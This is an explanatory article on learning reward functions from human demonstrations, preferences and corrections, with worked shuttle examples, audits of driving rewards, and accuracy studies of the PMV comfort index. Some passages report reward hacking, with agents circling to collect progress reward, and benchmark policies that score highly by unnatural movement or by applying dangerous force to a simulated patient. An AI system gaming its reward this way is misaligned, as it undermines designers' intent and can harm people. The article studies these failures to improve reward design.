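# Learning reward functions from human demonstrations, preferences and corrections

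## Reward functions and the ways people can teach them

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses what people do and say to estimate the goal a machine should pursue. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts, such as the controller of a robot or a vehicle) improves by trial and error, guided by a number it receives after each step. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Researchers who work with games and simulators usually write the rule themselves, but for many practical tasks nobody has a satisfactory rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. Reward learning instead estimates the rule from human feedback.

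### Basic terms

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formal model, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a vehicle, this includes its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The agent takes an action, such as turning the wheel by some angle, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the full record of states and actions, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment.

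The agent's training aims at a large total, not at a large reward on any single step. The total is the return:

return = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. For a vehicle that makes 20 decisions a second, 100 steps is only five seconds, so the choice of γ can decide whether the agent brakes for something at the far end of the street. If a task has a definite end, such as a single ride, designers can set γ to 1 so that all rewards count fully.

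Most reward functions combine features, which are measured quantities such as distance covered or energy used. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this linear form in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

The true reward expresses what the person wants, and the learned reward is an estimate of it. Policy regret measures the loss caused by the difference between them. It is the true return of the best available policy minus the true return of the policy the agent learned. Some papers use a different baseline. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures regret against the expert who supplied the demonstrations, without assuming that the expert is optimal, so an agent that perfectly matches a mediocre driver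 has zero regret.

### A shuttle with two features

Consider a driverless shuttle whose reward is w₁ times progress minus w₂ times jerk. Progress is the distance gained along the route. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as a jolt. On ride A the shuttle makes 10 units of progress with 6 units of jerk. Ride B is slower and smoother, with 8 units of progress and 2 of jerk. Without discounting, the returns under three sets of weights are:

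| w₁ | w₂ | Return of ride A | Return of ride B | Better ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 14 | neither |
| 3 | 1 | 24 | 22 | A |

Ride A has the higher reward exactly when 10w₁ − 6w₂ exceeds 8w₁ − 2w₂, which means w₁ must be more than twice w₂. Which ride is best depends on how much jolting a passenger would accept for a faster trip, so measuring the rides more precisely can't settle it.

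Suppose the passengers' true weights are 1 and 1, and the shuttle has learned 3 and 1. It chooses ride A, which has a true return of 4, over ride B, which has a true return of 6, so the regret is 2. If it had learned 1.5 and 1, the weights would still be wrong, but it would choose ride B and the regret would be zero. An inaccurate reward can therefore be harmless for one pair of rides and cause regret for another. The reward in this example also cannot penalise passing too close to a cyclist, whatever the values of w₁ and w₂, because distance to cyclists is not one of the features.

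### What the person does and what the machine records

In a demonstration, a person performs the task, such as driving a shuttle along its route, while the machine records the state and the person's action at every step. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, stored throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second from a simulated car, together with camera images, laser scans, speed and the position of the lane ahead. Such recordings contain no rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward function behind them.

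A pairwise preference requires less of the person. A passenger watches or experiences rides A and B and says which was better, and the machine records the two trajectories and the answer. The passenger does not need to know how to drive. Kaufmann and colleagues count this as a main advantage of such feedback. Another they give is that the feedback concerns the behaviour people want from the machine, which often differs from the behaviour they would demonstrate themselves. However, each answer carries very little information, because it shows which ride was better but not by how much.

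People make corrections while the machine is acting. For example, a safety operator on the shuttle brakes early before a bend, or a factory worker pushes a robot arm away from a fragile object. The machine records what it was about to do, when the person intervened, and the size and direction of the change. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that most work on physical corrections had changed the robot's current movement but not its reward function. If the shuttle treats the operator's braking as feedback about the reward, it should also approach the next bend differently.

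### Why not simply copy the driver?

A demonstration shows an acceptable action for every recorded state, so a policy can learn directly from it, without a reward. Behavioural cloning trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the driver's action from the state. It needs no trial and error and no theory of what the driver wanted. Foster and colleagues describe it as the dominant approach when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings.

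Behavioural cloning is weak in states the recordings don't cover. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the data only show what to do there. Sooner or later the cloned policy makes a small steering error and brings the shuttle closer to the kerb than the driver ever went. With no example to follow there, it is likely to make another error and drift further from the data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can average as many as T²ε errors over T steps. The T is squared because the first error can come at any of the T steps and can lead to errors at up to T steps after it. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 1,200. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the drive would average 0.12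 errors if each stayed isolated, and 144 in the worst case.

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a racing game where a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. More laps from a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and showed few recoveries from mistakes. The researchers then let the learned policy drive, asked the expert for the right steering for the images it encountered, added the answers to the data and retrained. After 15 rounds of this procedure, which they call DAgger (for dataset aggregation), the kart no longer fell. In their second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when standing right against one, and it got stuck. DAgger fills such gaps, but an expert has to remain available and, in a real vehicle, somebody has to let an unreliable policy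 drive.

Researchers are still working out how bad the drift must be. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow only in proportion to the length of the task, and need not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Their result for a deterministic expert requires a particular training objective (the logarithmic loss), a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and a class of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. By contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a smooth deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with task length relative to its errors on the expert's data, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. The two results are compatible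 because the guarantee from Foster and colleagues depends on matching the expert's actions in a strict sense, which Simchowitz and colleagues show is impossible when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuous range. They also find ways to avoid this exponential growth, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that cover a wider spread of states.

Some clones drive well. Kieto trained one on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot and reports that it drove for hours without a collision, including on routes absent from the training data. But the car was alone on the road and received its lane positions from the simulator's own map, and Kieto classifies the result as an observation, not a controlled measurement. The result still shows that the risk of drift varies with the data and the policy.

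Another option is to infer the reward. A penalty on jerk applies beside the kerb as much as in the middle of the lane, so an agent that has the reward can plan or practise its way back from places the driver never visited. It might also outperform the driver, since Yu and colleagues point out that an agent trained only to imitate is limited by its demonstrations, whereas trial and error can take an agent past them. But much of this benefit comes from the practice, and the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers inverse reinforcement learning when the agent gets no further contact with its environment. A learned reward also doesn't automatically transfer to new surroundings. Larian and colleagues stress that demonstrations mix a person's aims with the conditions in which the person acted. For example, a driver who rarely brakes may dislike jerk, or may have had an empty road.

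### Feedback as a choice among options

To get from behaviour to a reward, a method needs an assumption that connects them. Most methods assume that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × return), where exp is the exponential function:

P(person picks c) = exp(β × return of c) / sum of exp(β × return of c′) over all options c′

The number β describes how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the person picks the best option more often, and in the limit always picks it. In the shuttle example with weights 1 and 1, ride B has a reward 2 higher than ride A. A passenger picks B 73% of the time if β = 0.5, 88% if β = 1, and 98% if β = 2. Doubling both weights and halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with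 strong ones.

Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. Psychologists and economists have long used the same formula. For two options it is the Bradley-Terry model, and for whole demonstrations it underlies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Jeon and colleagues justify it by imagining someone who settles for a return that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Among the choice patterns that fit this description, the formula gives the one that assumes the least beyond it, and a wider margin means a lower β.

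Their larger contribution, which they call reward-rational choice, is to apply the formula to nearly every sort of feedback. Doing so requires a set of options that the person chose from and a mapping, called the grounding, from each option to a trajectory, so that each option has a return. For a pairwise preference, the options are the two rides shown, and the grounding is trivial. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the driver could have produced. Summing over them is usually intractable, so practical methods approximate the sum. Larian and colleagues instead break a demonstration into single actions and score each by the return obtainable after it. For a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. A push has no return of its own, so the grounding smoothly bends the robot's planned trajectory until it passes through the point the person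 moved it to. A simpler treatment gives a correction only two options, the original trajectory and the corrected one, which makes it a preference in which the person supplied one of the alternatives. Even an emergency stop fits, because the operator could have let the shuttle continue.

The machine uses this formula to learn by Bayes' rule. It starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability that the person would have made the observed choice under that reward, and rescales the results so that the beliefs sum to 1. Suppose the shuttle considers the weights (1, 1) and (3, 1) equally likely and takes β to be 1. A passenger then says they prefer ride B. The probability of that answer is 88% under the first pair and 12% under the second, so belief in (1, 1) rises from 50% to 88%. A second, independent answer of the same kind raises it to 98%. The machine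 can update on demonstrations and corrections in the same way, each with its own β if necessary, provided that they are independent of one another given the reward.

The set of options a person chooses from largely determines how much a piece of feedback reveals. In an example by Larian and colleagues with five items of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights most. A good demonstration beats many alternatives at once, while a comparison rules out only the weights that favour the losing trajectory. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the range most, because they can rank any trajectory against any other.

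These methods all assume a model of human behavior that may be wrong, a problem known as misspecification. The parameter β allows for random slips but not for habits. If a driver regularly brakes late through inattention, the learned reward will give little weight to jerk. Errors also arise when the model is wrong about which options the person had. If a speed limiter kept a driver to 30 km/h and the model leaves it out, she will appear to prefer that speed. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a poor model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

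### Kinds of evidence

Researchers test these methods with proofs, simulations, human experiments, audits and deployment records, which support different sorts of claim. A proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but real drivers and passengers may not meet them. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true reward and can therefore compute regret exactly, but the "person" is often a program that obeys the Boltzmann formula, in which case success is weak evidence that the method works for people who don't. Experiments with human participants can test the formula itself, at least for the participants and tasks in the study, but they usually lack a known true reward to score the result against. By auditing a reward function that somebody has already written, researchers can discover that it ranks the wrong ride first before anyone trains an agent on it, though not how often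 the fault would matter on the road. Deployment records come closest to what a shuttle operator would want to know, because they cover real users under real conditions. They are also the hardest to interpret, since a company that introduces a learned reward tends to change other things at the same time.

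## Audits of reward functions written by hand

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited the reward functions in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive a car. They included all 13 such papers they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and added six from respected venues devoted to autonomous driving. They then arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 for close study and wrote to the authors, because most of the papers left out details that affect the return.

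The researchers applied eight checks:

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; of the 8 in the close study, none gave a guarantee |
| Preference order | A worse ride has a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 reward functions |
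| Loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in ways the reward encourages | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| Missing features | The reward leaves out an outcome people care about | No count |
| Redundant features | The reward counts one outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, time step or similar details | 9 of 10 papers |

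A failure on any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward function, while a failure on the others is only a reason to look more closely. For example, a reward that omits passenger comfort does not penalize jolts, but how much that matters depends on the task.

### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

For the preference-order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car. Nine of the 10 tasks allowed collisions, and the reward functions for seven of them gave the crash a higher return.

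The reward function published with CARLA, the simulator Kieto used, can give a car more points for crashing than for staying parked. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 points for fully leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a 1 km trip, a car that reaches 60 km/h, then leaves the lane and crashes halfway gets about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, compared with 0 for a parked car and 1,003 for a completed trip. Another of the reward functions deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle but gives 60 points every tenth of a second for driving at 60 km/h, so driving at that speed makes up for the penalty in less than a fifth of a second.

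A completed trip still scores about twice as much as a crash under these rewards, so an agent that can avoid a crash gains by doing so. The trained cars therefore didn't necessarily aim for crashes. The fault matters when the agent can't be confident of arriving, for example on an icy road. A sensible driver might stay at home then, but under these seven reward functions setting out is better than staying parked, however likely a crash is.

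The returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths that some papers didn't give. They also summed rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting to train their agents. They expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

Suppose a parked shuttle scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores +100, and a trip that crashes halfway scores −100. This reward passes the preference-order check because the crash comes last. To find out how much risk it accepts, an auditor looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

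p × 100 + (1 − p) × (−100) = 0

The solution is p = 0.5, or one successful trip for every crash. The successful trip covers 10 km and the crashed one 5 km, so one crash per 15 km is acceptable under this reward. For any such reward, the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

Multiplying the crash penalty by 10 raises the break-even distance between crashes to only 105 km. If the operator will accept no more than one crash per 800,000 km, the shuttle must complete about 80,000 trips for each crash. Those trips earn about 8 million points, so a crash must score about −8 million to offset them.

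The two published reward functions that had ranked the crash below the parked car both failed this test. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Its indifference point is about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 110 metres, since Knox and colleagues assume a crossing is about 20 metres long. The other, the strictest of the nine, has an indifference point of roughly one crash per kilometre.

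For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. Under even the strictest reward function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as this estimate and still be acceptable. The human figure is rough, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. One of the nine reward functions deserves an exemption because it was written for a racing game.

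A designer might defend a small crash penalty as a training aid. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so under a large penalty its best option is to stay parked, and it may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues respond that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They didn't test either remedy and left the question for future work.

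Choosing the true value is a separate problem. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Other outcomes are harder to price. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. The value of being dropped off halfway depends on what the passenger wanted to do at the destination, which the car usually doesn't know.

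The audit covers only published research, with the newest papers dating from 2020, so it can't show what companies put in their vehicles. A company may keep its reward function private, combine it with fixed safety rules, or not use reinforcement learning at all. California requires companies to report collisions and how far their test cars travel between disengagements (when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over), but these reports don't reveal what the software is optimising. Researchers may also write a reward only to demonstrate an algorithm in a simulator, where crashes are harmless.

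### Reward shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long drive gives an agent little to learn from. Designers therefore add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. The shaped rewards in the audit encouraged cars to keep to the middle of the lane, steer straight, overtake or avoid changing lanes. Each is a sensible rule of thumb but can be wrong in a particular case. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

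Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the stated reward in a way its designers did not want. Knox and colleagues found one mild case. The designers of the racing agent rewarded it for staying near the centre of the track and reported that this kept it from taking the best racing line. In worse cases from other tasks, agents have learned to go round in circles, repeatedly collecting the same reward for progress without ever reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues object to blaming the agent for this, since it is correctly optimising a flawed reward.

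In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one form of shaping is safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a ride from s₀ to a final state s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

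because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of all final states to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the ride began. Potential-based shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the policies that were best before are still best.

For the shuttle, let Φ be the number of kilometres covered so far and let γ = 1. The shuttle gains a point for each kilometre forward and loses one for each kilometre back, so it can't gain by driving in circles. If it crashes after 5 km, the potential drops from 5 to 0 and it loses the 5 points it had gained. If it completes the 10 km trip, it loses 10 points at the end, which the true reward for arriving has to outweigh. A parked shuttle gains and loses nothing. The shaping total is zero in all three cases, but the shuttle gets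 an immediate signal when it heads in the right direction. The progress term in the CARLA reward is similar, except that a car that crashes keeps its 500 points.

Potential-based shaping can't correct flaws in the true reward. If a crash scores higher than a parked car under the true reward, it also does under the shaped reward. The method also requires the designer to write the true reward separately from the shaping, and none of the eight closely studied papers with shaping described such a separation.

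### What trial and error does to a reward

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards followed roughly the same routine. They chose some features, trained an agent, and changed the weights or features until the agent drove acceptably. The practice extends beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

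Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a simulated grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, so the true reward is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. To help the agent learn faster, a designer can instead choose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

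Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the true task. The rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, the correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. They call a reward function overfit if it beats an alternative under the settings used to tune it but loses to it across a wider range of settings. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a reward function tuned with one algorithm tends to favour that algorithm.

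They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward function was not the one the task called for. Many of these functions worked only in some layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions were valid, against 47% when the two were as far apart as possible. Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had discarded an earlier attempt that did much better than the one they submitted under at least one standard algorithm.

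Participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they judged each situation by itself. One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Drinking gives 0.3 at every step, while an agent that leaves for the food may become thirsty and receive −1 at each step of the way back. The driving rewards that favour a crash have a similar fault, since a modest reward for speed adds up to a very large one when the car receives it 10 times a second.

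The experiment used one small artificial task, chosen because its true reward is known. It doesn't show how often professionals make such mistakes when they have months to work on a reward. But the participants had only four numbers to set and a clear statement of what counted as success, so their job was easier than designing a reward for driving.

### Rewards written by non-experts

People without technical training might specify objectives better if they could state a goal without assigning numbers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with 15 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, and then had to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour. They specified goals by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and rewards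 by giving points to combinations of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for exiting the task while holding the suitcase.

To the researchers' surprise, 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. The usual mistake with goals was to include something that happened along the way. For example, a participant would tick "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end. A reward can include such intermediate steps more naturally. When a new group of five watched videos that highlighted when each fact stopped being true, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. In another variant, 15 participants gave points only to facts, not to actions, and 67% of both the goals and the rewards were correct.

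Participants still found rewards harder to write than goals. In the main study, they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 seconds to write a goal, and 87% said goals were easier. Fifteen other people had to pick the video that matched a given objective, and they were right more than 90% of the time with both methods.

These results are consistent with the failures among Booth and colleagues' experts, who had a much harder task. Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if it reproduced one video, which its writer could see, in a world with no randomness and only six or seven facts. The experts' reward had to work in every layout of the grid, including layouts they hadn't seen.

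### Scoring and revising a reward

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends the preference-order check from one pair of rides to many pairs of trajectories. For each pair, a person says which trajectory is better, and the designer computes which one has the higher return. If the two rankings agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, and there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q). A reward function that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. A score of 1 means it agrees on every pair, and −1 means it disagrees on every pair. The full formula enlarges the denominator to allow for ties.

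In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps designers. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of landings, an expert's preference for each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on this group's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a lower workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

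Muslimani and colleagues therefore also have an algorithm choose the reward. They replace the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so the algorithm can improve the reward in small steps. In three simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander, rewards trained this way did at least as well as those trained with the usual method for learning from preferences.

The coefficient can miss differences that the indifference-point test detects. The three shuttle outcomes, from best to worst, are arriving, staying parked and crashing. Crash scores of −100 and −8 million both produce this order, so both get the top coefficient of 1, even though a crash every 15 km is acceptable under the first and only one every 800,000 km is acceptable under the second. To distinguish them, a designer would have to ask people about the risk of a crash as well as about single rides.

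Language models can now take over much of the trial and error in designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods in which a model writes reward functions as code, an agent trains on them, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, agents trained on eight generated rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Most of the six methods had surprisingly similar performance, and only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped.

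The same study found that high benchmark scores could hide bad behaviour. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmarks. Two of the researchers watched the videos and judged the movement unnatural in all nine. To check that this wasn't caused by the training, the researchers wrote simple policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable scores. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both from the research team, rated the movement, but the force measurement does not depend on their judgement.

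### Treating a written reward as evidence

These failures suggest that a machine shouldn't take a written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that it should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. Their method uses the same choice formula that reward learning applies to demonstrations and preferences. Here the options are the reward functions the designer could have written:

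P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour it produces in the training setting)

A designer is therefore likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour where she tests it. The formula makes no assumption about what the reward does elsewhere. The machine uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible true rewards from the written one.

Suppose the shuttle's designer tests it only on dry roads and writes a reward that has no term for flooding. The shuttle assigns probabilities to two possible true rewards, one with no penalty for driving through a flooded street and one that subtracts 8 points for it. On dry roads, each ride has the same return under both. The designer is therefore equally likely to have written this reward in either case, and the shuttle's probabilities for the two don't change. But the shuttle learns about jerk, because the test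 rides included bends and junctions. If the designer had cared much more about jerk than the written reward implies, a different reward would have produced better test rides, and she would probably have written that one.

The shuttle then comes to a flooded street that would save it 5 points' worth of time. If it took the written reward literally, it would drive through. If the two possibilities are equally likely, driving through still gains 1 point on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the machine plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. In the worst case, driving through loses 3 points, so the shuttle goes round.

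The calculation needs a lot of computing because the machine has to compare the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written and solve a planning problem for each. The researchers try two approximations. One compares the written reward with a random sample of alternatives. The other runs the written reward in the training setting and treats the resulting behaviour as demonstrations, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

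"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a grid called Lavaland. The training map had dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of the test map was lava, which the written reward didn't cover. A cautious robot that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors agreed on every terrain during training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot headed for places that both sensors identified as the target. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. The problem became much harder for every method when the robot received the output of a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

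A robot that plans for the worst case by avoiding everything unfamiliar will also miss unexpected opportunities, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. Their method also requires the candidate rewards to include the true reward or something close to it. Their experiments used a program as the designer, so they did not test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula allows for.

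Many participants in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones, which fits the assumption behind inverse reward design. But 17% of the submissions failed even in the easy layouts, and most participants tended to score each situation by itself. The formula in inverse reward design treats a designer's errors as random, so a machine that used it could wrongly infer that the designer wanted the effects of this shared habit.

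## How well comfort indices match what people report

A reward function can also fail because one of its features measures the wrong thing. Comfort is a useful test case because researchers can ask people in a room or vehicle how they feel and compare their answers with the comfort index the machine uses. The largest such comparisons come from heating and cooling.

### The Predicted Mean Vote

The most widely used index of thermal comfort is the Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), which Fanger developed in 1970. It uses a heat-balance calculation to turn six inputs into a score from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to 3 (hot). Four inputs describe the room: air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two are the person's metabolic rate (how much heat the body produces) and how well their clothing insulates them. A companion formula, the Predicted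 Percentage of Dissatisfied (PPD), converts the PMV into the share of people who would be unhappy with the temperature. CEN's *EN ISO 7730:2025* (2025), the latest European edition of the main international comfort standard, still uses both.

PMV suits an automatic controller because it condenses a room into one number. A simple reward for each time step would be

reward = −|PMV| − λ × energy used

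where λ sets how much comfort the building gives up to save energy. Suppose a room has a PMV of 0.8, λ is 0.1, and cooling the room to a PMV of 0.3 takes 3 extra units of energy. The agent gains 0.5 for comfort and loses 0.3 for energy, so it cools the room. If the occupant already felt neutral, the agent has spent energy on making a comfortable person cooler. Other controllers aim for a range instead of zero. For example, Conceição, Conceição and colleagues (2023) describe a heating and cooling system that uses the three comfort categories in ISO 7730, each of which lets PMV stray a different distance from neutral.

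### PMV against 56,771 votes

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compares the index with occupants' votes from more than 50 field studies around the world. The studies are collected in the ASHRAE database, named after the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Of its 107,583 records, 56,771 include both a vote on the seven-point scale and a PMV for the same conditions.

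PMV matched the occupant's vote 34% of the time and was wrong by one point on average. It was most accurate when it predicted "neutral", which matched 43% of votes. Only 11% of occupants felt cool when it predicted "cool", and only 7% felt cold when it predicted "cold", both below the 14% expected from picking one of the seven points at random. More than half of the people in rooms predicted to be cool or cold felt neutral or warmer. Accuracy was similar in air-conditioned and naturally ventilated buildings, but only 25% in homes.

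Neutral was also the most common vote, with 23,035 of the 56,771. A formula that always predicted neutral would therefore have been right 41% of the time, more often than PMV. It would be useless to a controller because its prediction would never change, but the comparison shows how little the six inputs added to PMV's accuracy. Cheung and colleagues also built a simple model from air temperature alone that was more accurate than PMV on this database.

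The PPD formula was also inaccurate when it used PMV as its input. It predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied in a neutral room, but about 25% of occupants found conditions unacceptable where PMV predicted neutral. Where PMV predicted cool or cold, about 75% found conditions acceptable. A controller that minimises |PMV| would heat many of these rooms even though the occupants already found them acceptable.

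A later analysis of the same database, Tartarini and Schiavon's *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* (2025), reached a similar result. The original formula and ASHRAE's modified version were each right about a third of the time. Tartarini and Schiavon recommend using PMV only between −0.5 and 0.5, because a score outside that range shows which side of neutral people are on but not how far. They also found that 68% of people who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer. This undermines the common practice of counting every vote between −1 and 1 as comfortable. Schiavon worked on both analyses, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. *AutoTherm* (2022), which covers vehicle cabins as well as rooms, provides some evidence from other data, because PMV also failed to predict how warm or cold its participants felt.

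PMV may work better as a control target than these figures suggest, because a controller tries to keep it near zero, where it is most accurate. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tested three methods of controlling a space by the PMV of a group, using 697 votes collected after the controller had acted. Depending on the method, 87% to 98% of the votes were within one point of neutral, but only 53% to 60% were exactly neutral. Given what Tartarini and Schiavon found about people who feel slightly warm, the higher figures probably overstate how many people were content.

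### Why the match is poor

A building can measure its air temperature, but rarely each person's clothing or activity. Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* that users of PMV therefore often assume or simplify these inputs. Field researchers also have to estimate them, so some of the errors in the database may come from bad inputs rather than the formula. The source of these errors hardly matters for a controller, because it would have to make the same kind of assumptions.

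The formula also assumes uniform and steady conditions (*Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings*, 2022), but real rooms have draughts, sunny windows and people who have just come in from outside. Cheung and colleagues suggest that PMV did worst in homes because people there have more ways to adapt, such as changing clothes. The students in Fanger's climate chambers could not adapt in these ways.

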